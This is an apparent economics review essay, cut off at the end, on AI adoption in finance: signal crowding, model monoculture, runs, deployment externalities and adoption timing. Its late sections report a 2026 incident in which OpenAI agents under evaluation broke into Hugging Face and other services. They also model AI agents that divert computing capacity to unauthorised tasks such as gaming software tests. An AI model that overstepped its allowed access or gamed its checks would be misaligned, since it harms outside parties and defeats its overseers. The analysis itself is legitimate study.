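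Crowding among these funds is unlikely to explain why they lost their advantage. From 2014 to 2020 they held only about 0.3% to 0.6% of US hedge fund assets, and their share didn't rise sharply until 2021, years after the advantage was gone. Other traders may have used similar methods without advertising them, or the early signals may have faded for reasons unrelated to AI.

Strategies based on news show a similar decline. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had ChatGPT judge whether headlines were good or bad for a company, then simulated trading its shares accordingly. They measured performance with the Sharpe ratio, the return above the risk-free rate divided by how much that return varies. Before trading costs, the ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see this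 as suggestive evidence that wider use of language models made prices more accurate. But the largest drop was between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes another news-based strategy, tested by Didisheim and colleagues. The strategy's Sharpe ratio over five-year periods fell from about 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018. They attributed the fall to crowding as asset managers began to apply language models to the news.

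Other researchers still find an advantage. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, ranked US mutual funds by how closely their trades followed machine-learning signals. The top tenth outperformed the bottom tenth by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk, despite growing adoption. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% more a year than their risk would explain, while other kinds of fund gained nothing.

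These results are hard to combine because the researchers mean different things by AI adoption. Meng and Chen cite a finding that 91% of institutions use AI or plan to. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reports a survey with the same total in *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025): 54% of asset managers used AI in their strategies or research, and 37% planned to. Only 14% considered it a key part of the investment process. ESMA also found 145 EU funds that publicly said they used AI to invest, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of other funds. Only about 30% of them appeared to let AI drive their decisions. Meng and Chen treat 70% of institutions as AI traders, which probably overstates how many trade on AI forecasts.

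### Do AI funds make the same trades?

Meng and Chen argue that crowding can persist even though funds have a reason to look for signals that others haven't found when a common one stops paying. They say that the best data are available to everyone, and that managers feel safer using proven methods than unusual ones. They add that AI lets rivals copy a new signal within days, so even a fund that finds one has little time to profit from it.

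So far, data on hedge fund returns support the objection. Chen and colleagues found that the returns of pairs of AI-driven hedge funds had an average correlation of only 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other hedge funds. A correlation of 1 means that two funds' returns rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no tendency to do so. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an August 2025 version of the same paper reported that AI funds moved together more than other funds did.

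Holdings data suggest modest similarity among funds that use AI. In *Implications of AI Usage for Financial Stability*, Leung, Wong and Lu (2025) of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority compared 2,698 equity funds that used AI with similar funds that didn't, from January 2022 to June 2024. When other AI funds together raised their holdings of an asset by 1%, an AI fund tended to raise its own by 0.18%. The figure for funds without AI was 0.14%, so most of the similarity was unrelated to AI.

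The purpose of the AI mattered more. Funds that used it to predict asset values traded in the same direction as one another (a figure of 0.20), but slightly against funds that used AI for other purposes. Leung and colleagues also found that the value-predicting funds bought risky assets during market stress, while funds that used AI to read market sentiment sold them.

Language models can produce much more similar advice. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the errors in daily buy and sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so asking all three was hardly better than asking one. The test covered only 24 large US stocks. *Quant-Arena* (2026) compared strategies that nine AI models had built. The models' rankings of stocks had an average correlation of 0.47, but two models' lists of 75 top-ranked stocks typically shared only about nine names. Two funds can therefore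 use similar forecasts and still buy mostly different shares.

Trading differently from others also seems to bring some reward. investingLive (2026) reported on *Mimicking Finance*, a working paper in which an AI model learned to predict 71% of active funds' trades. Outperformance was associated with the trades it couldn't predict.

Meng and Chen's point about rapid copying is plausible, but it doesn't support a general claim of overinvestment. Quick copying can leave too little reward for discoveries that benefit the wider economy, as with the industrial improvements Pigou discussed. Funds may then spend too little on finding new signals, even while they spend too much competing over the ones they all know.

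## How does widespread use of similar AI models create a common risk?

When many firms share a bad forecast, they all lose at once. This risk is separate from crowding, which reduces the profit from a good forecast.

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year. If they use unrelated models, their failures are independent and average one a year. If they all use one model and fail together, the average is still one a year, but all 100 fail at once about once a century.

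Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance that its AI model fails. The expected number of failures is 1 whether the firms use unrelated models or all share one, so the two cases are equally bad if each failure does the same damage regardless of how many others occur. But damage often grows faster than the number of failures. When one lender's credit model breaks down, its customers can borrow elsewhere, but they have nowhere to go if every lender's model breaks down. If damage equals the square of the number of failures, expected damage with unrelated models is the square of the average number of failures (1) plus the variance (0.99), or about 2. With a single shared model, it is 1% of 100², or 100.

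When a firm picks the most accurate model, it has no reason to count the added damage from firms failing together, because its own chance of failing is 1% whether or not it shares a model. If 99 firms already share a model and the last one joins them, expected damage rises by 1.96. Each existing user adds about 0.02 to the harm from joining. Because a firm ignores this harm, it will join for even a small gain in accuracy. If its own model would fail 2% of the time, the shared model halves its risk, and every other firm has the same incentive. Yet 100 unrelated models that each failed 2% of the time would cause expected damage of only about 6.

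A *monoculture* is a state in which many firms rely on the same or very similar models. It adds to *systemic risk*, the risk that many firms fail or suffer losses at once and damage the wider economy. In this example, if the firms divide equally among m unrelated models, expected damage is 1 + 99/m, so it falls from 100 with one model to 50.5 with two and 10.9 with ten.

### Why more users don't dilute the risk

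Banks and insurers rely on separate losses averaging out across a large group. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain why losses don't average out this way when AI agents share a model. In their example, each agent's own mishaps cause an average of 0.15 units of harm. The shared model also has a 3% chance of a fault, such as a bad update, which adds 1 unit of harm per agent. Expected harm per agent is therefore 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 units.

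Risk here means the average harm per agent in the worst 5% of cases. As the number of agents grows, their separate mishaps average out to 0.15 per agent. The shared fault strikes in 3 of every 100 cases and adds 1 to the harm per agent. All 3 are among the worst 5, so the average harm in those 5 is 0.15 + 3/5 = 0.75. Adding more agents can't reduce the risk below 0.75, but without the shared fault it would fall to 0.15.

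Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation in which they varied whether the agents shared a model. They calculated how much money per agent would cover losses in all but the worst 1% of cases. The amount was $2,245 for a single agent. It fell to $153 each for 256 independent agents, but only to $782 each for 256 agents sharing a model. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the fivefold gap isn't an estimate for real firms.

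Faults also spread more easily among agents that use similar models, because an attack written for one model often fails against another. Suppose each agent is linked to four others on average, and a compromised agent infects each of them half the time. Each compromised agent then infects two others on average, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the group. If the agents use different models and infection succeeds only a fifth of the time, each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, and outbreaks stay small.

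Using different models doesn't fully protect against this risk. In another of the paper's examples, agents share no model but respond to one another, so each one's harm rises by a fraction of the group's average harm. If that fraction is 10% in normal conditions, average harm rises from 0.15 to 0.15/0.9, or 0.167. If the fraction rises to 60% under stress, average harm becomes 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. With stress 3% of the time, average harm in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, compared with 0.17 overall. It is not yet known whether real agents copy each other more under stress, but experiments could test this.

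### When a better algorithm leads to worse choices

A shared model can do harm even when it works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

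Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's staff rank the best candidate first 69% of the time, and the algorithm does so 72% of the time. Under one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of the person hired is as follows.

| Who uses the algorithm | Firm A | Firm B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133.4 |
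| Firm A only | 68.2 | 66.1 | 134.3 |
| Both firms | 66.3 | 66.3 | 132.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But both firms do worse when both use it than when neither does. When Firm B adopts the algorithm after Firm A, Firm B gains 0.2 and Firm A loses 1.9. The two firms' combined total is highest when only one uses the algorithm, because the other firm's independent ranking sometimes identifies a good candidate whom the algorithm underrated.

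Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on each list must be better, on average, than the second name on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. But the firm's staff would find someone better if the rival weren't using the algorithm either, so at that point both firms would do better if neither adopted than if both did. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, adopting it is strictly better for each firm, but both still end up worse off than if neither had adopted.

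The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, the two firms lose about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one common model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and another kind of error, a firm can even do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

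Social welfare here means the total value of the hires to the firms, so the benchmark is the best total they could reach by cooperating. The harm comes from business stealing, in which a firm with a better list takes good candidates whom its rival would have hired. A much more accurate algorithm still benefits both firms. A perfect ranking would raise the total in the table to 150.

### Would AI make financial runs worse?

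In a run, many investors withdraw their money at once because each expects the others to do so. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model investors who must decide whether to run or stay after a shock. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis, while running earns nothing. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who get their money out exceeds θ, the resilience of the financial system.

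Each investor has a slightly different estimate of θ and can't be sure what the others will do. An investor who is indifferent between running and staying considers every share of runners, from none to all, equally likely. The chance that the system survives is then θ, so staying breaks even when bθ = c. A crisis occurs whenever θ is below c/b. With b = 10 and c = 4, the system collapses if it can't withstand withdrawals by 40% of investors.

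AI can give investors more accurate estimates of θ. The threshold stays the same, but fewer investors run when the system is sound, and almost all of them run when it isn't. Crises therefore become more severe but no more likely. Using a wider variety of models wouldn't prevent this, since investors act alike only because each one's estimate is nearly right.

Separately, if investors put enough weight on the same data, each can use them to predict what the others are likely to do. The same level of resilience can then lead to either calm or a run, depending on what everyone expects. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI systems with common training data and similar designs make this more likely.

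Speed raises the threshold itself. Suppose a human investor who tries to run gets out in time with probability p, an AI investor always gets out, and AI investors make up a share μ of the total. If everyone tries to run, a share (1 − μ)p + μ succeeds, and the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

With the same b and c, and p = 0.5, the threshold is 20% without AI and 30% when half the investors use AI. A system that can withstand withdrawals by 25% of its investors survives without AI but collapses when half of them use it.

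Danielsson and Uthemann expect that a crisis that once took days or weeks will unfold in minutes or hours. This prediction rests on their judgement of how fast AI can act, because decisions in the model are simultaneous and the model has no measure of duration. They also think AI can stabilise the system, depending on the size of the shock and how well prepared the authorities are.

### How much could shared errors deepen a crash?

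In *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, the companion to their paper on alpha, Meng and Chen (2026) quantify the danger of shared errors. Suppose AI funds all become too pessimistic about a company and sell its shares, so the price falls. The lower price does damage, for instance by making it harder for the company to borrow. The funds then retrain their models on the worse data and sell again. If each round is r times as large as the one before, the total effect is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) times the first round.

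They calculate r as φρβ/λ′, where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, β is how strongly prices affect the underlying value, and λ′ is how far trades move prices. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54. A 10% loss would grow to between 11.8% and 15.4%.

The inputs are uncertain. Meng and Chen set φ at 0.70, which is probably too high, as in their other paper. They base their ρ of 0.60 on a finding that returns differed 36% less among AI-using institutions than among others, but the low correlations that Chen, Sialm and Xu found among AI-driven hedge funds suggest a lower value. Meng and Chen base their β of 0.28 on how long gaps between prices and underlying values last, and they acknowledge that such gaps also last while investors are learning. The product of these three values is 0.118, so r is in their range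 only if λ′ is between about 0.34 and 0.78.

The formula also divides by price impact, a step that is as doubtful here as in their model of alpha. Their claim that r grows faster and faster as adoption spreads depends on this step.

The data on actual holdings test only part of the theory. Meng and Chen used the quarterly reports that large US investment managers file with regulators to measure how similar their portfolios were, on a scale from 0 (no holdings in common) to 1 (identical portfolios). Average similarity rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the period to 2022, and reached 0.131 during the Covid-19 crisis in 2020. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

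Portfolios became more alike, though only slightly by the first measure, but AI may not be the cause. Index investing and the growth of a few giant technology companies could have had the same effect. Meng and Chen tried to rule out such explanations and describe what remains as "suggestive causal evidence." The comparison also ends in 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT.

The holdings data provide even less evidence on whether AI makes crashes deeper. In the theory, AI users make the same errors in calm and stressed markets, so their returns should not spread out more in a crisis. The spread stayed about the same for AI users, at 1.08 times its calm level, while it rose to 1.41 times for other institutions. This fits the theory, but the data include few crisis quarters. Quarterly reports also can't show what happens within a day. The paper's figures for moves within a day, including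 a fall of 8.5% in 15 minutes during the August 2024 crash in Japanese shares, come from its model, so there is no direct evidence for the multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54.

### Do more similar models do more damage?

Simulations can vary only how alike the models are, but not all of them do. Meng and Chen simulated a market with 500 institutions over about 20 years. The largest fall in prices was 13.8% when 10% of institutions used AI and the similarity of signals was 0.3, and 39.8% when 90% used AI and similarity was 0.7. Since both adoption and similarity changed, we can't tell from these two figures how much of the difference came from similarity. The same is true of their estimate that cutting similarity from 0.7 to 0.3 would reduce the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08, because they lowered adoption as well. When they only capped similarity at 0.5, the improvement was modest.

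Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, designed an experiment that separates AI traders' forecasts from how they encode market data before forecasting. It compares two groups of traders. Forecasts differ by about the same amount within each group, but in one group the traders encode the data in similar ways. Both groups first trade in a calm market and then face a series of large shocks. Qiu and Han expect the group with similar encodings to behave normally until the shocks, then sell together. If they are right, a regulator who compared only forecasts in calm periods would miss this risk.

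An experiment by Hansen and Lee, which Nagaraj and Lee describe, shows how AI agents can share a mistake. The researchers gave the agents a trading signal in which red meant good news and green meant bad news, and told them all the probabilities. In about a quarter of all decisions, the agents made outright errors: they bought on bad news or sold on good news. The models had apparently learned the usual human meaning of the colours.

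*Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (Toledo, Dimotta Bré and Montes-Rojas, 2026) presents evidence from real markets and argues that the danger comes from similarity, not from algorithms as such. If 100 funds make unrelated errors, the variance of their average error is one hundredth of a single fund's. If 60% of the error variance is common to all of them, the average error has about 60% of a single fund's variance, and adding more funds barely reduces it. Funds therefore disturb a market when their models are similar, but can steady it when their models differ.

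Toledo and colleagues tested this using data on money flowing into and out of shares in 19 emerging markets from 2000 to 2024. Herding by algorithmic funds made outflows larger after changes in US monetary policy, but only when markets were already volatile. Faster trading alone had no comparable effect. The herding result is weaker without the data from the 2008–09 crisis, and it depends on how they define a period of stress. Since that crisis came long before today's AI models, the study is better evidence about herding than about AI.

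### When a shared model is still the better choice

A shared AI model may be reliable enough to justify the risk of a common failure. In the 100-firm example, it would have to fail less than once in 5,000 years to do less expected damage than unrelated models that each fail once in 100 years. If damage grew only in proportion to the number of failures, any improvement in reliability would be enough. Whether a shared model is worth the risk therefore depends largely on how quickly damage grows as more firms fail together, which none of these economic models measures.

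Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the 2021 hiring model to any number of firms and sources of advice. They proved that when each firm chooses its advice for its own benefit, firms together still get at least half the best possible total. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that each ranking is more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order.

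To see why, consider the candidates the firms would hire under the best possible choice of advice. Suppose that, when firms choose selfishly, rivals with earlier turns hire candidates who account for at least half of this group's total value. Then the selfish outcome already achieves at least half of the best total. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes. The firms could capture it by switching to the advice they would use in the best case, and since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well. Kleinberg and colleagues call this reassuring, though in some cases the firms lose nearly half the possible value. Their limit also leaves out harm to outsiders, which the 100-firm example depends on.

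In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture against the objection that a person rejected by one employer's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. When employers do share one, the runner-up at one firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. Their argument applies less well to lending, where the number of loans isn't fixed and banks can approve anyone who scores above a cut-off.

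Hedden and Raghavan accept that several different algorithms use more information than a single equally good one. But a combination of all of them, used by every firm, would do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. They aren't sure that combining them is practical. A combined system would also give every firm the same supplier, so an outage there would stop them all.

AI traders may also be less alike than people fear, since the stock lists in *Quant-Arena* overlapped little. Some might soften a crash by buying risky assets under stress, as the value-predicting funds did in the Hong Kong study.

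### What financial authorities have concluded

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its scientific advisers reported on AI in December 2025, and Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2026) summarised the findings in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. They named five features of AI that could make existing risks worse: similar models, dependence on a few suppliers, speed, excessive trust, and the difficulty of monitoring complex systems. They warned that models trained on past data may all underestimate the same rare events. When news of one arrives, the models' users may all discover the mistake at once and rush to sell.

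Cecchetti and colleagues thought that adjusting existing rules, mainly on capital and liquidity, would probably be enough to keep the financial system resilient, but that the use of similar models and reliance on a few suppliers might require changes beyond the current framework. They analysed how AI could interact with known weaknesses and did not measure its effect on past crises.

Other official bodies have raised similar concerns. Danielsson and Uthemann list the Bank of England, in a 2025 publication, among the authorities that have recognised AI's implications for financial stability, but say most authorities are still slow and conservative in their own approach to AI. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity, go further than the ESRB's advisers. They argue that monitoring can't remove the risk of a common failure, and that the only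 solution is to limit in advance how many firms depend on one model.

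## Do firms that bear only part of the harm adopt AI too early or install too much?

A firm's AI can harm outsiders even if no other firm uses the same model. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported a break-in. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it publishes. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they also entered four other public services.

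OpenAI decided how to run the evaluation and stood to gain from what it learned. Hugging Face had no say, but had to detect and investigate the intrusion. That cost is external unless OpenAI pays it. Constantin reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026) that Hugging Face had asked for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Constantin also reported, in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026), that the plaintiffs in a later lawsuit argued that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, and that OpenAI said the claim had no merit.

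If OpenAI had to pay for all the damage, the cost would lower its private return, and it would have a reason to consider the risk in advance. The $100 million is only a demand, so it doesn't measure the harm. The incident also arose from a developer's test rather than a firm's everyday use of AI. It is a clear example of an external cost, but we need a model to work out how such costs affect adoption.

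### How widely to deploy AI that attackers could exploit

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, D, and how much to spend on security, S:

profit = (C + R)D − D²/2 − [D/(D + S)] × LCD − S

C is the AI's capability, R is how ready the firm is to use it, and L is how severe a breach would be. The first term is the benefit of AI, and D²/2 is the rising cost of reorganising work around it. The chance of a breach is D/(D + S). It rises with deployment, which gives attackers more ways in, and falls with security spending, which closes some of them. A breach does more damage when the AI is more capable because the firm gives a more capable AI wider access to its data.

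Suppose C and R are both 2. If breaches were impossible, the firm would choose a deployment level of 4. With L at 1.25, the model's value for financial services, it lowers that to 1.84 purely to protect itself.

Now suppose a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm. A planner who counts both losses would choose a deployment level of 0.53. The firm deploys more than three times that much, even though its choice looks cautious compared with a level of 4. A firm's caution therefore doesn't show that it is taking outsiders' losses into account.

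A regulator who can limit deployment but can't control security spending would set deployment lower still, at 0.26. The firm buys only enough security to protect itself, so each unit of deployment is more dangerous to outsiders than it would be under the planner.

| Industry | Outsiders' loss per $1 lost by the firm | Firm's choice | Planner's choice | Choice of a regulator who can't control security |
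|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | $0.50 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The values of L follow IBM's 2024 figures for the average cost of a breach in each industry, but the losses to outsiders are illustrative. The table therefore shows how the model works and is not an estimate of how much AI these industries should use.

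In this model, the planner never deploys more AI than the firm because outsiders can only lose from it. If customers gained from the firm's AI in ways the firm couldn't charge for, the planner might want to deploy more than the firm does.

Better AI can lead a firm to deploy less of it. In the healthcare example, deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 when capability reaches 5. The drop occurs only if firms give more capable systems wider access. If a firm limits each system to the data its task requires, better AI leads to more deployment.

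The model has no rival firms, so it can't produce a race to adopt. In the financial services example, the firm is better off keeping an old system with a capability of 0.5 (worth 1.76) than upgrading to one with a capability of 2 (worth 1.69). Competitors who upgrade might force it to follow, but the paper mentions this possibility without modeling it.

### How long should society wait?

The breach model assumes that the firm knows the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when to adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that the models harmed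 students' learning.

People learn about the danger as time passes. In the numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the technology is dangerous, to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

Let O be a sector's yearly output with the old technology and N its output with the new one. The sector should switch when

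N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain the loss to a sector that is stuck, which is the old output it gives up plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new output. Damage is δ times output. Dividing by the interest rate ρ minus a growth rate g gives the present value of all future years.

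Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as the danger seems less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman set the interest rate at 4%, the old technology's growth at 2%, the chance of getting stuck at one half, and damage at one to five times output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

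A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly because faster growth raises the possible loss by more than it raises the benefit of switching. Suppose a sector's damage would be four times its output. If the sector gets stuck with the technology, its yearly net loss is three times its output and grows along with the technology. The present value of that loss is 3/(0.04 − 0.026), or 214 years' output, with slower growth, and 3/(0.04 − 0.038), or 1,500 years' output, with faster growth, which is seven times as large. The benefit of switching rises by less. After 40 years, it is 21% of the new technology's output with slower growth and 51% with faster growth. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, because most of the technology's value lies far in the future.

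This result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. There, faster growth justifies more adoption, because the technology would eventually be worth using even after a disaster.

The result also depends on the assumption that a stuck sector never escapes. If it could escape after ten years, the loss would be about 28 years' output with slower growth and 30 with faster growth. The two losses would be almost equal, so faster growth would be a reason to switch sooner.

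Another assumption is that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, holding every sector back would also delay learning. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it might then make sense to try the technology in a few sectors first.

### Why firms switch too soon, and in the wrong order

Firms in this model follow the same rule as the planner, but they count only the damage that they would bear themselves. Suppose that firms in the sector above would bear half of the damage. With the other settings unchanged, the rule gives these dates:

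| Growth of the new technology | When the sector should switch | When firms switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 40 | Year 29 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 54 | Year 37 |

Firms also wait longer to switch when the technology grows faster, but the extra wait is too short. They switch 11 years too soon when growth is slower and 17 years too soon when it is faster.

Sectors may also switch to AI in the wrong order, because the firms that would bear the least damage go first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose platforms' use of AI would cause damage equal to five times their output, and they would bear one fifth of that damage. Hospitals' use would cause damage equal to three times their output, and they would bear two thirds of it. Hospitals should switch first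 because they would do less damage, but platforms switch first because they would bear damage equal to their output, while hospitals would bear twice theirs. The number of sectors using AI could therefore be right at every date even though the wrong ones were using it.

A separate tax for each sector can correct both the timing and the order. The tax must equal the expected damage that firms ignore, μλη(δ − γ)N/(ρ − g_N), where γ is the part of δ that they bear. In the sector from the table, with 2.6% growth, the tax starts at 71% of output and falls to 12% by year 40 as the danger seems less likely over time.

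If every sector pays the same tax, all of them wait longer, but the platforms still switch before the hospitals. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaves the others free to choose. They prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage. A regulator would still need to know which sectors could do the most harm, which is also one of the general difficulties with taxing AI.

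### When AI agents divert computing capacity

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on how many firms use AI. In Pinter's model, it depends on how much computing capacity firms' AI agents divert to an unauthorised task, such as gaming tests of their software. An agent values both the firm's profit and its score on that task. The owner knows this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until

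share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from one more unit of useful work = gain in score from one more unit of diversion

Wages help to limit diversion. Suppose all the agents halve the capacity they devote to useful work. With one set of Pinter's illustrative values, the resulting scarcity raises the profit from one more unit of useful AI work by 59% if wages don't change. But firms with less useful AI also want fewer workers, and because the number of people looking for work is fixed, wages fall by 13%. With cheaper labour, the profit rises by 74% instead, which gives the agents a stronger reason to return to useful work.

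The risk of a common loss weakens this discipline. Diversion can harm other firms, and Pinter cites the Hugging Face break-in as an example. In the model, more diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of every firm's income but doesn't change the agents' scores. With a 20% chance of losing half of all profits, firms expect to keep 90%. Useful work is worth 10% less to an agent, while the score is worth as much as before. The agents therefore divert more, which raises the risk again.

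This feedback can give the same economy two stable outcomes. In an example where the common loss destroys 99% of output, agents may divert either about 3% of capacity, with a 14% chance of the loss, or about 87%, which makes the loss almost certain. If agents expect heavy diversion elsewhere, they also expect their own firms to keep little profit, so they see little reason to do useful work.

### Three effects that investors ignore

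Owners decide how much capacity to install before the agents divide it up. Each owner correctly predicts how much its own agent will divert, but takes wages and the common risk as given, which is reasonable for one small firm. But if all firms install more, three effects reduce the benefit.

The *price effect* comes from higher wages, which lead agents to divert more of the new capacity. Output therefore rises by less than each owner expected.

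The *incentive effect* comes from the agents' response to risk. The extra diversion makes a common loss more likely, so agents expect their firms to keep less profit. The agents then divert still more, which further reduces the gain in output.

Even if output didn't change, people would be more likely to lose part of their income. This is the *direct risk effect*.

The social return minus the private return is the sum of these three effects. All three are negative if the feedback from risk is weak enough that each additional unit of diversion leads, through higher risk, to less than one further unit. In Pinter's example, firms install one unit of capacity, where the marginal private benefit equals the marginal cost of 0.200. The marginal social benefit there is only 0.141, and the socially best capacity is about 0.86.

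The price effect disappears if owners hire workers before the agents divide up the capacity, but the other two effects remain. If owners could prevent diversion altogether, all three effects would disappear and firms would install the right amount.

Better checks on agents are therefore an alternative to limiting capacity. For instance, a software firm could use hidden tests so that an agent gets less credit for code that only appears to work. But Pinter found that more checking doesn't always help. When all firms check more, useful production rises, which pushes up wages and makes useful AI work less profitable. Moving a little money from capacity to checking does raise welfare, because it reduces diversion and risk without reducing useful output.

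### When one sector installs too little

With two sectors, firms in one of them can install too little AI. Suppose a final product combines software with consumer devices. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work then pays better in the software sector, and agents there divert less. Device makers aren't paid for this benefit, so they may invest too little.

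In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 61% of capacity in the software sector but only 0.25% in the device sector. Adding a unit of software capacity raises total diversion by 0.634 units, while adding a unit of device capacity reduces it by 0.021. The next table shows the effect of a very small charge on AI capacity, with the revenue returned to households. Each figure is the change per unit of the charge.

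| Sector that pays | Software capacity | Device capacity | Total diversion | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | −0.440 | +0.019 | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Devices only | +0.021 | −0.484 | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both | −0.419 | −0.465 | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A charge on software raises welfare because it reduces capacity in the sector where most of the diversion occurs, while a charge on devices lowers it because it shrinks the sector whose growth keeps software agents doing useful work. Charging both sectors the same amount raises welfare, but by less than charging software alone. The gains are small. A common charge equal to 10% of the average cost of installing another unit raises welfare by as much as a 0.047% increase in consumption would.

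Pinter also tried 27 combinations of how strongly the agents in each sector valued their scores. A small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of them, and a small common charge did so in all 27. The case for expanding the device sector disappears if buyers can easily replace software with devices, because the price of software then rises too little to make up for higher wages, and software agents divert more.

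### What AI models' estimates can show

To find plausible values for the one-sector model, Pinter asked versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to assess an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms. Each AI model gave three assessments, estimating how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if agents diverted 10%, and how much income would survive such a loss.

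Under the central estimates, agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, and the annual chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and only one outcome is possible. If these estimates are about right, the feedback from risk is weak for now.

But the exercise can't establish that they are right. Low diversion is mostly an input to the exercise, because the AI models estimated it directly, and their estimates are guesses about agents much like themselves. Pinter also had to assume other important values, such as how much AI contributes to production.

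The more pessimistic answers give very different results. In two of the 36 scenarios the AI models supplied, the chance of a common loss is about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found a case with three possible outcomes by combining values from within the ranges in one assessment, though none of the AI models had proposed that combination. All these calculations take the amount of capacity as given, so they can't measure how much firms overinvest.

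## Can firms that replace workers with AI shrink the demand they all depend on?

When a firm replaces employees with AI, those workers have less to spend, and much of the spending they cut would have gone to other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas study this effect in *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, a firm that automates keeps all its wage savings but bears only part of the fall in demand, so competing firms automate more than would maximise their joint profit.

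### How the layoff model works

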